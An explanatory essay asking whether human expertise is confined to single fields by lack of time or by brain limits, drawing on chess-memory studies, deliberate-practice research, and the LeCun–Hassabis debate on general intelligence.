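# Is human expertise confined to single fields by lack of time or by the limits of the brain?

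## What experts have that novices lack, and what needs explaining

Expertise is reliably superior performance on the representative tasks of a field. A field is a body of tasks that share knowledge and methods, such as chess, cardiology or contract law (researchers often say "domain" instead). In *Expert Performance*, Ericsson and Charness (1994) restrict the study of expertise to superior performance that a person can reproduce on demand. This excludes a single brilliant discovery but includes a player who beats nearly everyone week after week. Most people who reach this level do so through years of deliberate practice, which is effortful practice designed to improve performance, with feedback.

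Few people who reach the top of one field go on to reach the top of a second, and a chess grandmaster has no particular gift for reading heart scans. The usual explanation is that life is too short to master several fields. Other explanations are that the brain sets the limit, or that fields have too little in common for skill in one to help in another. The question has gained new interest with AI models, which learn from the recorded work of experts in every field at once. It helps to know what an expert has acquired before choosing between these explanations, and two old experiments on memory are still the best place to look.

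### The master and the scrambled board

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think, and found little difference. Chase and Simon (1973) recount in *Perception in Chess* that his masters considered about as many moves as weaker players did, perhaps fewer, and searched to much the same depth, but considered better moves. On a memory test, however, masters could rebuild an unfamiliar position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds, while players below that level could not.

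William Chase and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie-Mellon University, repeated the test with a master, a Class A player (a good amateur) and a beginner. They took positions from published games between strong players, some from the middle game with 24 to 26 pieces and some from endgames with 12 to 15. They also scrambled real positions by moving the pieces to random squares. The player saw each position for five seconds, then set up what he remembered on an empty board.

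| Player | Middle game, pieces right | Endgame, pieces right | Quiet middle-game puzzles, share right | Scrambled middle game, pieces right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | about 8 | 81% | about 2 |
| Class A player | about 8 | about 7 | 49% | about 2.5 |
| Beginner | about 4 | about 4 | 33% | about 3 |

The master remembered four times as much as the beginner on real middle-game positions, but slightly less than the beginner on scrambled ones. (In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) read the values for scrambled boards off the original study's graph.) Chase and Simon added the puzzle positions because their master recalled only 16 pieces, well short of de Groot's masters, and because he had complained that some positions came from the middle of an exchange and made no sense to him. His score rose from 62% to 81%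 on these quieter positions, but the other two players improved by about as much, so the puzzles were probably just easier for everyone.

A better memory in general can't explain this pattern, since it would have helped with the scrambled boards too. Chase and Simon proposed that the master sees chunks, which are familiar patterns stored in long-term memory and recognised as single units. Short-term memory then needs to hold only a label for each pattern, which the player can use to recall the pieces. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed the gaps between pieces as the players put them down. Successive pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend one another, stand on neighbouring squares, or share a colour and type. Pieces separated by longer pauses were related in these ways not much more often than by chance. The master's first chunk in a middle-game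 position averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three stock kinds: chains of pawns, the standard formation around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

The master recalled larger chunks than the beginner and also more of them, 7.7 per middle-game position against 5.3. If everyone has the same short-term memory, the number of chunks should have been about the same. Chase and Simon acknowledged that they had not expected the difference. They tested only one player at each level, which is a thin basis for a result that went into so many textbooks.

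Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments that had used random positions, mostly as a control, with viewing times of ten seconds or less. In 12 of them, the strongest group remembered more of the random boards than the weakest did. The exception was the famous 1973 study. If skill made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur less than two times in a thousand. So the master's advantage on random boards is real, but it is small. Players remember about one extra piece for every 400 points on chess's Elo rating scale, compared with about five extra pieces in positions from real games. The stronger players did not guess more freely, since masters placed no more wrong pieces than weaker players in the data that Gobet and Simon could check.

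Chunks can account for the small advantage too. Someone who knows a great many patterns will occasionally recognize one that has appeared by chance on a scrambled board, and a computer simulation that learned chunks from real games showed the same modest gain. Another paper by the same pair, *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, estimates that a master knows about 50,000 patterns. It also reports that recall is worse for mirror images of positions. The master seems to have learned each formation on particular squares, and so only partly recognizes it on the other side of the board.

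Chess masters' advantage disappeared outside chess, at least in the few studies that Gobet and Simon could find. In one, from 1927, a Russian team gave top masters psychological tests, including one of visual memory on eight-by-eight grids. The masters did better than ordinary people only when the material related to chess.

### From 7 digits to 79

People who are already experts when researchers first study them may have been unusual to begin with. To avoid this problem, Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, watched someone with no special skill acquire one. Their subject, whom they called SF, was a student with an average memory and, for a college student, average intelligence. His name was Steve Faloon, and in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* Ericsson remembers him as about as typical an undergraduate as he and Chase could have hoped for.

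The task was digit span. An experimenter read out random digits, one per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. He did this for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for two years. At first he managed about seven digits, as most people do. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that after more than 230 hours he could manage 79.

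On the fourth day SF said he could not improve further, but on the fifth his digit span jumped. He was a keen long-distance runner and had begun to treat groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Over the following months he extended the scheme, using ages for groups that could not be times. He could not read 896 as a time, because no time is written with 96 seconds, so he made it a very old man of 89.6. After 100 sessions he was coding 95% of the digits in ways like these, about two thirds of them as times.

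The codes alone are not enough to recall 79 digits. Short-term memory holds perhaps seven items, and seven groups of four digits make only 28. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, describe the other half of the skill, which they call a retrieval structure. This is a plan, fixed before the list begins, for sorting the groups into larger groups, and those into still larger ones, so that the person knows where to look for each group afterwards. Two other trainees show how much this added. One invented an elaborate code based on dates and times of day but never a retrieval structure. She got stuck at about 18 digits and gave up after about a hundred hours. The experimenters taught SF's whole system to the other, who was also a runner. After about 75 hours, he was ahead of where SF had been at the same point.

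After SF had practiced with digits for three months, the experimenters switched him to letters, and his span fell back to about six consonants. The 79 digits often quoted beside this figure came much later, since his digit span had reached only 38 after about six months. But Chase and Ericsson later reported that when he could recall about 80 digits, his span for consonants was still a normal seven or so. His gains with digits had therefore not carried over to letters.

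His short-term memory itself seems not to have grown. He never coded a group of more than five digits, and he had trouble keeping more than three or four groups together at one level of his plan. *Can short-term memory be trained?* also concludes that the gains in cases like his come from long-term memory and that there is little evidence of any change in the underlying capacity. It describes an experiment in which people who practised remembering letters and locations got better at remembering words. People who practised searching for shapes on a screen improved just as much, so the result is not good evidence that memory practice increases capacity.

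Transfer is the effect of learning one thing on learning or performing another. Psychologists call it near transfer when the tasks are similar and far transfer when they are only weakly related. Going from digits to consonants looks about as near as transfer can be, because the listener and the instructions stay the same and only the symbols change, but SF showed none. The reason is fairly clear. He had learned to remember digits as mile times and old men's ages, and he couldn't do that with consonants. His retrieval structure might have worked for letters too if he had had a way to turn them into meaningful groups.

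In a 2016 book with Robert Pool, Ericsson concluded from results like these that there is no such thing as developing a general skill. Andy Matuschak quotes the passage in *Efficient chunk schemas usually encode domain-specific attributes* and calls it likely too strong. That seems right, because people with trained memories have systems that work for names, numbers and arbitrary lists, as long as the items come slowly enough. SF's skill was narrow partly because the task was so fast.

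### Two facts that are easy to run together

The experiments bear on the first fact that needs explaining, which is that skill in one field does not carry over to another. Meta-analyses of far transfer have since tested this between fields that differ much more than digits and letters do.

Few people master more than one field, and this also needs explaining. Ericsson and Charness quote an ancient Greek version of the observation, that the gods do not generally give one person more than one gift. It rests more on common experience than on any careful count, and it depends a good deal on how high one sets the standard for mastery and how finely one divides the fields. But hardly anyone disputes that such people are rare.

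Whether expertise transfers between fields is a separate question from whether people master several. Imagine a woman who stays thirty years old for two centuries. She spends fifteen years on chess, fifteen on cardiology, fifteen on contract law, and so on until she has mastered ten fields. Suppose nothing she learned in one field helped her in another, so the tenth took her as long as the first. She would be an expert in ten fields without any transfer between them. Now imagine someone whose training in mathematics would halve the time she needs to learn physics. That is a lot of transfer, but she may well never master aubject other than mathematics, because she has a job and children and no pressing reason to start again.

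A lack of time directly explains only why few people master several fields. It explains why the cardiologist never learned law, but not why her years of cardiology didn't count as years of law. Similarly, SF had practised remembering lists of digits for months, but when the lists switched to letters, he did no better than if he had never practised. More hours of digits would not have helped him. The explanation based on time also depends on skill failing to transfer, because hours run short when each field requires its own. If the same hours counted towards five fields, a normal life would be long enough to master all five.

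### Three accounts, and what "machinery" covers

The time account is that people master few fields because a lifetime is too short for the practice that more would take. The machinery account is that limits of the brain would keep expertise narrow even if people had far more time. The content account is that skill stays in its field because it consists of specifics, such as what a castled king looks like in chess or what counts as a good time for a mile in running, and fields share few of them.

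More than one of these explanations may be true, and much of the difficulty lies in the word "machinery", which covers four different things that a learner brings to any field. The first is storage capacity, or how much a brain or a network can hold, which can sometimes be measured in bits. The second is the speed of learning, or how much practice it takes to acquire a given skill. The third is working memory, the handful of items that a person can keep in mind and work on at once. The fourth is how the learner generalises, or which features of an example it keeps and which it throws away.

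A learner could be well off in one of these respects and badly off in another, and the symptoms would differ. If storage were the bottleneck, we would expect interference, where learning or retaining one thing worsens performance on another. The cardiologist would get worse at cardiology as she learned law. Working memory seems unlikely to limit performance within a field. SF's working memory stayed the same while his performance rose more than tenfold, and the chess master's seems to have been ordinary too. Neither experiment tested whether a small working memory gets in the way when a problem requires knowledge of two fields at once.

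Slow learning raises a different problem, because its effects look the same as those of a shortage of time. If people could learn chess to master level in a hundred hours, a lifetime would have room for dozens of fields. The time account therefore assumes a certain speed of learning, and "too few hours" could equally be described as "too slow a brain". The only way to tell the two accounts apart is to ask what would happen if people had far more hours and the same brains.

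An explanation based on how people generalise is also hard to separate from the content account. A mirrored chess position is nearly the same as the original if it is described by which piece guards which. Masters still recall it less well, because they have stored the pattern together with its squares. We could say either that the two boards share little or that the masters fail to pick up what they share. A learner that stored only the relations between pieces would presumably have noticed no difference. How much two fields have in common therefore depends partly on who is learning them, and it would be useful to compare people with another kind of learner.

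### A learner with different limits

Language models are the obvious candidate. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values and run text through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word), and the training procedure changes each parameter very slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. They usually then add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass certain tests. The model produces many attempts, the program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The first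 stage resembles an enormous amount of reading, and the second is closer to deliberate practice. The comparison is natural because developers can train one model on practice material from every field that has left a written record, including chess, cardiology and contract law, in quantities that no person could get through in a thousand lifetimes.

The comparison changes both the hours and the machinery, so it cannot separate their effects. A model that does well in both cardiology and law has trained on both, so its performance does not show that skill has passed from one to the other. Its competence in each may be coverage, which is competence that comes from training on that field, with nothing carried over from others. The woman with ten fields and no transfer had only coverage. Testing for transfer in a model requires measuring how training on one field changes its performance in another,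 or how well it performs in a field left out of its training.

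## The case that time is the limit

Simon and Chase (1973) knew of nobody who had become a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, with less than about ten years of intense preparation. They also estimated that a master had spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours playing or studying the game.

If one field takes that much time, it is not surprising that few people master a second. But the psychologists who followed up this work mostly wanted to know why one violinist outplays another. They rarely asked why so few violinists also become cardiologists, so the time account extends their findings to a different question. Edward Thorndike came close to that question in 1921, in a passage that Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) quote in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. He had noticed that clerks with years of daily experience add numbers far more slowly than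 they can when they try. His first explanation was that "we have too many other improvements to make".

### The ten-year rule

Ericsson and his co-authors turned the observation about chess into a general rule of about ten years' preparation. They cite studies that found similar periods in tennis, swimming, long-distance running and mathematics. Composers took even longer, averaging about twenty years from their first study of music to their first outstanding piece. In chess the rule had few exceptions at the time, and Bobby Fischer needed only a year less. It now has more, and *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) lists several, including Magnus Carlsen, who hardly played until he was eight and was a grandmaster at thirteen. So expertise usually takes about ten years, but some people need less.

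Years of experience alone do little to improve performance, according to Ericsson and colleagues. They describe typesetters with about ten years in the trade who still raised their output by 58% to 97% within twenty weeks once their employer paid a bonus for it. At work, people mostly do what they can already do and get few chances to work on a weakness. A baseball batter sees perhaps 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, but several hundred in three hours of practice with a pitcher to himself.

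On this view, performance depends on hours of deliberate practice, and three things limit those hours. Someone has to pay for teachers, travel and facilities. Practice is not much fun, so the learner has to want the result badly. It is also tiring, and people can sustain only as much as they can recover from by the next day or week, usually about four hours a day.

### How many fields fit into a life

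A simple budget shows what these figures imply:

fields mastered = hours available ÷ hours per field, but never more than capacity ÷ storage per field

People who think time is the limit assume that the brain has room to spare, so only the hours available for learning matter. Without that assumption, a person's brain might fill up before they ran out of time.

The best figures for the hours needed to master a field come from chess, because Elo ratings measure players' skill. In a questionnaire, Gobet and Campitelli asked 104 Argentinian players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, how many hours a week they had spent on chess in each year of their lives. They then used old rating lists to find when players had reached 2,200 points, the threshold for a master. For the 34 players with the necessary data, reaching that level took 11,053 hours on average. The fastest needed 3,016 hours and the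 slowest 23,608.

Someone who practises four hours a day, 350 days a year, for 45 years accumulates 63,000 hours, enough to master between five and six fields if each takes the average time. The result depends heavily on how many hours a field takes and how high the standard is. Mastery in this study is well below the top level of the game, and *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) mentions an estimate of about 25,000 hours to win international piano competitions.

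| Standard reached | Hours per field | Fields in 45 years at four hours a day | Fields in 45 years at one hour a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess master, fastest player | 3,016 | 20.9 | 5.2 |
| Chess master, average | 11,053 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Chess master, slowest player | 23,608 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Winner of international piano competitions | about 25,000 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The average covers only players who became masters, and some others in the sample had put in more than 25,000 hours without reaching that level. The expected number of hours for a beginner picked at random must be higher, and for some people no number may be enough. The average also includes tournaments and practice with other players, while the four-hour ceiling applies to deliberate practice. Solitary study, which many researchers consider the closest measure of deliberate practice, averaged only 4,325 hours. If only solitary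 study counted towards the ceiling, 63,000 hours would be enough for fourteen fields.

The case that time is the limit also depends partly on a limit of the brain, or at least of the body. People stop practising after four hours a day because they are tired, and someone who could practise for twelve would have a ceiling of 189,000 hours.

The simplest explanation for why hardly anyone masters five fields is that hardly anyone has four free hours a day for 45 years. Adults have jobs, and most of what they do at work doesn't count as practice. The last column of the table, which assumes one hour a day, is probably closer to most people's lives. At the average number of hours per field, that leaves time for one field and part of another. But lack of time alone doesn't explain why people who do have the time, such as professional musicians and the idle rich, mostly don't master several fields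 either.

### Upkeep, early starts and rivals

Old skills need upkeep. Ericsson points out in a handbook chapter that some kinds of experience maintain or improve performance better than others. Suppose, for illustration, that each field a person has mastered takes one of her four daily hours of practice to keep up. The first field takes her about 8 years to master. The second takes 10.5, because she now has only three hours a day for it, and the third takes nearly 16. She finishes the third after 34 years and would need another 32 for the fourth. In a 45-year career she masters three fields, instead of the five or six she could master if old skills needed no upkeep.

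With four fields she would have no hours left, and living longer would not help. The woman who stays thirty for two centuries could never hold ten fields at once, because by the time she reached the tenth she would have let most of the others lapse. Only longer days or slower forgetting would raise her limit, and forgetting is a property of the brain. Including upkeep therefore makes the time budget more realistic, but it also means that the machinery account explains part of the limit. How large a part depends on how fast experts get worse when they stop practising, and the hour a day assumed here is only a guess.

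Starting age raises a similar difficulty, because most international-level performers begin as children and nobody can spend the same childhood on several fields. Ericsson and colleagues thought that an early start helps because it leaves more time for practice, but Gobet and Campitelli found that it helped in chess even among players with the same total hours of practice. In their sample, about one in four players who took up chess seriously by age 12 reached international level, compared with one in 55 of those who began later. Burgoyne (2019) also found that starting earlier helped after allowing for experience, though the advantage was fairly small.

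If this is right, people gain less from an hour of practice at forty than at ten, and most practice in a second field comes at the later age. Expertise would then be confined to one field because older brains learn less readily, or learn different things from the same games, rather than because people run out of time. But the evidence is not strong. Only about a dozen players at international level gave a starting age, and children who are serious about chess at ten may well have more talent or keener parents. Late starters did much better by a lower standard. More than half reached 2,000 points, a strong national level, compared with three quarters of early starters. That seems encouraging for anyone who wants to be good at a second field without being among the best.

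Competition matters most at the very top. A chess rating measures results against other players, so what a player needs to know depends on what the others know. Suppose two equally gifted people each practise four hours a day for twenty years, or about 28,000 hours. One spends all of that time on chess, and the other divides it equally between chess and law. The second has practised chess more than enough to become a master, but he will probably lose to the first.

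The standard also keeps rising as training improves. The winning speed at the world typing championship rose from 82 words a minute in 1904 to 147 in 1923. Two of the greatest violinists of Tchaikovsky's day refused to play his violin concerto because they thought it unplayable, but it is now part of the standard repertoire. Ericsson and colleagues therefore separate experts, who have mastered what a field already knows, from eminent people, who have to surpass everyone else and add something new.

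Competition of this kind would keep champions in several fields rare however long people lived. If everyone had two centuries, those who spent all of it on one field would presumably be at the top of it. So although extra time would make a single person a champion in several fields, giving it to everyone might not produce any more such people than there are now. But competition can't explain why so few people become merely competent in five fields, since a doctor who wants to know contract law thoroughly doesn't have to beat anyone.

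### What fills the hours

So far the budget has taken the time needed to learn a field as given. But the roughly 50,000 chunks a chess master knows seem few for the time it takes to learn them. In computer models of this kind of learning, storing a new chunk typically takes about eight to ten seconds. At that rate, a player could store all 50,000 in 111 to 139 hours. Even twice as many chunks would take less than 300 hours.

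The average master in Argentina trained for 11,053 hours, learning one chunk every 13 minutes. Storing the chunks takes little more than one per cent of that time, so something else must take up the rest.

Part of the time surely goes to repetition. Someone who has looked at a pattern for eight seconds may not recognise it a month later, and has to see it many times before remembering it. Games are also an inefficient way to encounter new patterns, because an experienced player already knows most of the formations on the board.

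A chess player also has to learn which patterns matter and how to respond to them. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* (Chang and Lane, 2018) describes Simon and Chase's theory that recognising a pattern brings to mind a move that goes with it. A pattern is of little use without a good move. Finding that move can take many lost games, because the player can't tell from a defeat alone which of forty moves was the mistake.

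If players spend most of their hours working out what to learn, better teaching could make a field much quicker to master, and more fields would fit into a life without any change to the brain. Some evidence supports this. Ericsson and colleagues cite research in which the average student with a private tutor did as well as the top 2% of an ordinary class. Chess players also seem to reach high levels sooner than they used to. Gobet and Campitelli suggest this may be due to computer databases and more tournaments, though they mention rising intelligence as another possibility. But Burgoyne tested Ericsson and Charness's prediction that formal instruction makes chess players' serious study more effective, and found no support for it.

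If most of the time goes on repetition and forgetting, then a field takes long to master because people learn slowly, which supports the view that the brain is the limit as much as the view that time is. The arithmetic can't settle this, but it does show that getting 50,000 items into a human memory doesn't take 11,000 hours. The estimate of 50,000 is also rough, and playing chess involves more than recognising patterns.

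### The dispute over deliberate practice

Ericsson and his colleagues claimed that practice is not only necessary, but that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance. They gave talent no important role, except for traits like height in some sports. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald tested this claim in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014) by pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants. For each activity, they squared the correlation between accumulated practice and performance to get the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in performance that is associated with differences in practice.

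They later published a correction, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the revised figures. The last column of the table shows the original results adjusted for measurement error, assuming a reliability of 0.80 for both practice and performance (a perfect measure would score 1).

| Activity | Variance explained, as first published | After the correction | First figures, adjusted for unreliable measures |
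|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 41% |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 33% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 28% |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| All together | 12% | 14% | 19% |

The low figure for professions matters because these are the fields in which most people would want a second expertise, but it is weak evidence against time being the limit. It comes from only 321 people, who were programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. None of them practised medicine or law. They may also have differed in what they knew before the studies began to count their hours. In education, the studies usually measured performance by a course grade or a grade average, and a good grade falls short of expertise.

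Most of the studies asked people to remember how much they had practised, often over many years. Practice explained 20% of the variance in performance in studies that used interviews, but only 5% in studies where people or computers logged the hours at the time. Macnamara and colleagues conclude that better measurement might weaken the link further. That is possible, but the studies with logs may have differed from the others in more than how they measured practice.

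When Macnamara and two colleagues published a second meta-analysis, of sports alone, Ericsson (2016) objected that they had counted almost any activity connected with a sport as deliberate practice, including play, competitions and watching games on television. By deliberate practice he meant what advanced music students do alone, on tasks set by a teacher, with a clear goal and immediate feedback. He and Harwell later distinguished this from purposeful practice, which is similar work without an expert teacher, like a chess player's private study, and from naïve practice, which is simply playing the game or doing the job. They excluded the results that they thought failed to measure either deliberate or purposeful practice, or that lacked a proper measure of performance. In the remaining results, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after a correction for unreliable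 measurement.

That correction accounts for much of the 61%. With the reliability of 0.80 that Macnamara and colleagues had assumed, 29% would rise to only about 45%. To reach 61%, at least one of the two measures must be noticeably less reliable than that. People plausibly remember their practice badly, but a claim that practice explains most of the differences should preferably not depend on the size of that error.

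Hambrick and colleagues objected that Ericsson kept changing the definition. He had sometimes written that a teacher must design the practice and sometimes that performers could design it themselves. In one commentary he rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the 2014 analysis, including a study of darts players that he had co-authored and a study of chess players that he had once praised as the most compelling evidence for his view. He was surely right that watching television is not practice. But he had accepted much of this evidence while it supported him, which makes his later, stricter standard hard to take at face value.

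Most of this dispute does not affect the argument that time is the limit. The percentages describe differences between people, not how much any one person gains from practice, and Hambrick and colleagues agree that training is necessary and can produce very large gains. If every player in Buenos Aires had practised for exactly 11,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in skill between them, even though chess would still take 11,000 hours to learn.

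The variation in how fast people learn is harder to reconcile with the view that time is the limit. At the fastest player's rate, 63,000 hours would be enough for about twenty fields. If people who learn chess quickly also learned everything else quickly, a few of them should have mastered ten fields or more, but such people seem to be extremely rare if they exist at all. Quick learners may be quick only in their own field, and they may also have the least reason to leave it. Gobet and Campitelli acknowledge that good players may practise more because winning rewards them. Someone who becomes a master in 3,000 hours is more likely to try for grandmaster than to take up another field.

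## The case that the brain's machinery is the limit

The slowest of the Argentinian chess masters needed nearly eight times as many hours as the fastest to reach the same rating. The length of a life can't explain that gap, and differences between their brains are an obvious possible explanation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that human intelligence is not general at all. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote the paper, made the same case while he was still at Meta. In a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and the term "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer.

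### Carlsen against the computers

They argue that natural selection tuned people for survival in the physical world, so walking across a room feels easy and chess feels hard. For computers, chess is easier than walking, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. On this view, people think their abilities are general only because they don't notice what they can't do.

The main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player of all time. The best programs play far better than he does, and Goldfeder and his co-authors add that such a program is not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

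This may well be true, but it concerns how high human skill can go, not how many fields one person can master. If Carlsen also qualified as a cardiologist and a contract lawyer, computers would still beat him at chess, but he would have mastered three fields by the ordinary human standard.

The argument from evolution has a similar gap. Evolution gave everyone roughly the same kind of brain, which might explain why no human plays chess like a computer, but not why one person plays chess and another reads heart scans. The cardiologist and the lawyer could presumably have swapped careers at eighteen, so their confinement to one field looks more like a limit on how much a person can learn than on what kind of thing they can learn.

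In remarks reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun blames people's poor chess on the brain's lack of speed and memory for exploring the tree of possible moves. That fits de Groot's finding that masters search no deeper than weaker players do. A player who could examine millions of positions would need to know fewer patterns, and could use much the same method in any game with clear rules. People can't do this, so they learn tens of thousands of patterns that are useless in any other game. A small working memory might therefore be part of the reason human skill consists of knowledge specific to one field. LeCun doesn't draw this conclusion, and it suits board games better than medicine or law, where nobody can list all the possible actions.

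### Anything computable, given enough time

LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. He called a system general if its architecture could learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

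Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is obviously close to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, finite memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hassabis says a brain could learn anything with enough time and memory, and he accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. His opponents say brains never have enough of either. To explain why there are so few polymaths, we need to know which runs out first, but neither side addresses this. A lack of time would support the time account, while a lack of memory or attention would support the machinery account.

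Each argument also has its own weakness. A person who can carry out any procedure cannot necessarily learn any skill. With enough patience and paper, someone could work through a chess program's calculations by hand, completing a few moves in a lifetime, without becoming good at chess. As for the sliver, nearly all possible problems are ones nobody would ever want to solve, such as memorising an endless table of random numbers. Chess, cardiology and contract law all lie inside the sliver, since people have mastered each of them. The sliver's size relative to everything outside it does not affect how many of the fields inside it one person can learn.

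Goldfeder and his co-authors also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every problem. They argue that a learner that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But someone who wants to master ten fields can still give each a tenth of their energy. Whether that is enough depends on how much a field takes, which is the same question that limited time raises.

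A better argument for this view comes from ecology, where an organism that can live in many environments tends to lack the ideal combination of traits for any one of them. If human skills worked the same way, learning law would make a cardiologist slightly worse at cardiology. The comparison is suggestive, but people learn their skills rather than inherit them, so we need evidence about learning to show that the same trade-off exists.

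### Modules, and why chess is a problem for them

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby developed the evolutionary argument in more detail from the late 1980s. They held that the mind consists largely of special-purpose mechanisms, often called modules, which natural selection shaped for problems that our ancestors faced repeatedly. Examples would be recognising faces and catching people who take a benefit without giving what they owe in return. They argued that a learner with no built-in assumptions would have too many possibilities to consider, so selection should favour mechanisms with the right assumptions built in.

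Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most people choose wrongly when the rule is an abstract one about letters and numbers. They do much better when they have to catch someone breaking a social rule, though the logic can be the same. Cosmides and Tooby took this as a sign of a module for detecting cheats. Other psychologists think people simply have more practice with rules about permission.

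If the mind is mostly modules, we might expect people to learn easily where they have a module and badly elsewhere. The main objection is that people learn chess and calculus, which are far too recent for anyone to have evolved modules for them. Hassabis made a similar point when he marvelled that humans had invented chess and the 747 with brains "evolved for hunter gathering". Defenders of modules can reply that people use old modules for new tasks.

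Brain scans give this reply some support. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2015), in *Rethinking Expertise*, review studies of the fusiform face area, which helps people recognise faces. It also seems to process chess positions in chess players, cars in car experts and medical images in radiologists. In one study, it responded differently to real and scrambled chess positions in experts, but not in novices. Researchers still disagree about whether this area evolved specifically for faces, but if practice can adapt it to chess or X-rays, evolution has not fixed which fields a person can master. The findings do raise the possibility that several skills compete for space in the same area, but that is a question about the brain's capacity rather than its modules.

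### Fast and slow learners

Goldfeder and his co-authors propose measuring an intelligence by how quickly it learns new tasks. This measure is much more relevant to breadth than Carlsen's results against computers, because a person who needs half as many hours for each field can master twice as many fields in the same time.

Psychologists have studied such differences mostly through general cognitive ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as a test of reasoning, working memory or speed, tend to do well on the others, and general cognitive ability is what the tests have in common. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, review how well such tests predict performance in many fields. The table gives some of the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

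| Activity | People | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Players in 19 studies | 0.22 |
| Chess, reasoning tests only | Unranked players | 0.33 |
| Chess, reasoning tests only | Ranked players | 0.10 |
| Music, one reasoning test | High-school band members | 0.25 |
| Music, one reasoning test | Music institute students | 0.12 |
| Job training | Trainees | about 0.50 |
| Military jobs, hands-on tests | In their first year | 0.34 |
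| Military jobs, hands-on tests | After more than three years | 0.22 |
| Civilian jobs, supervisors' ratings | After more than ten years | 0.20 |

Ability matters most while people are still learning a job. It is unclear whether it stops mattering once they are good at it. The chess figures suggest that it does, but nearly all the unranked players were young people who took a chess test, while nearly all the ranked ones were adults with Elo ratings, so the groups differed in more than skill. The review lists fifteen studies that compared the effect of ability at different levels of skill. Three found that it mattered less among the more skilled, ten did not, and two were unclear. Most of the studies were too small to settle much.

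The evidence on jobs is stronger because the samples are larger. Among 10,088 American military personnel, the correlation between ability and job performance fell after the first year and then stayed at about 0.2. An earlier analysis of the same project divided people into four groups by ability. The lowest group improved with experience, but even its most experienced members did not perform as well as the highest group had in its first year. Extra time on the job did not make up for slower learning, at least over the few years the study covered.

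Some experts can also reduce how much general ability they need. In a study of 263 Go players, reasoning ability correlated 0.27 with choosing good moves in test positions, but hardly at all with the players' rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest this is because the test positions were unfamiliar, whereas a skilled player in a real game can steer towards familiar ones. Someone who has just taken up a second field presumably can't do this, because everything in it is unfamiliar.

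Working memory appears to matter in some skills, though it seemed to play little part in SF's progress with digits. Among 57 pianists, deliberate practice explained 45% of the variance in sight-reading, and working memory explained another 7.4%. Working memory helped the pianists who had practised a great deal about as much as it helped the others.

All these figures may understate how much ability matters, because people who find chess too hard don't appear in studies of chess players. Kaufman (2007), in *Investigating the role of domain general mechanisms*, describes reasoning and working memory as a bottleneck at the start of learning any new task. Comparing great experts with lesser ones leaves out everyone who never got past that bottleneck. If he is right, ability could affect how many fields people master more than how good they are at one, because they have to get through the bottleneck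 again in each new field.

Still, the correlations are low enough to help explain why the fastest chess learners don't go on to master a dozen other fields. Suppose general ability is the only reason people who are good at chess are more likely to be good at music. It correlates 0.22 with chess and 0.25 with music in the largest sample, so skill at the two would correlate at 0.22 × 0.25, or just over 0.05. A fast start in chess would then barely predict how well the same player would do on the violin. General ability correlates 0.5 with performance in job training, so the same calculation for two kinds of training gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is higher but still modest. The calculation is only a rough guide, because these correlations measure how well people perform, not how many hours they needed.

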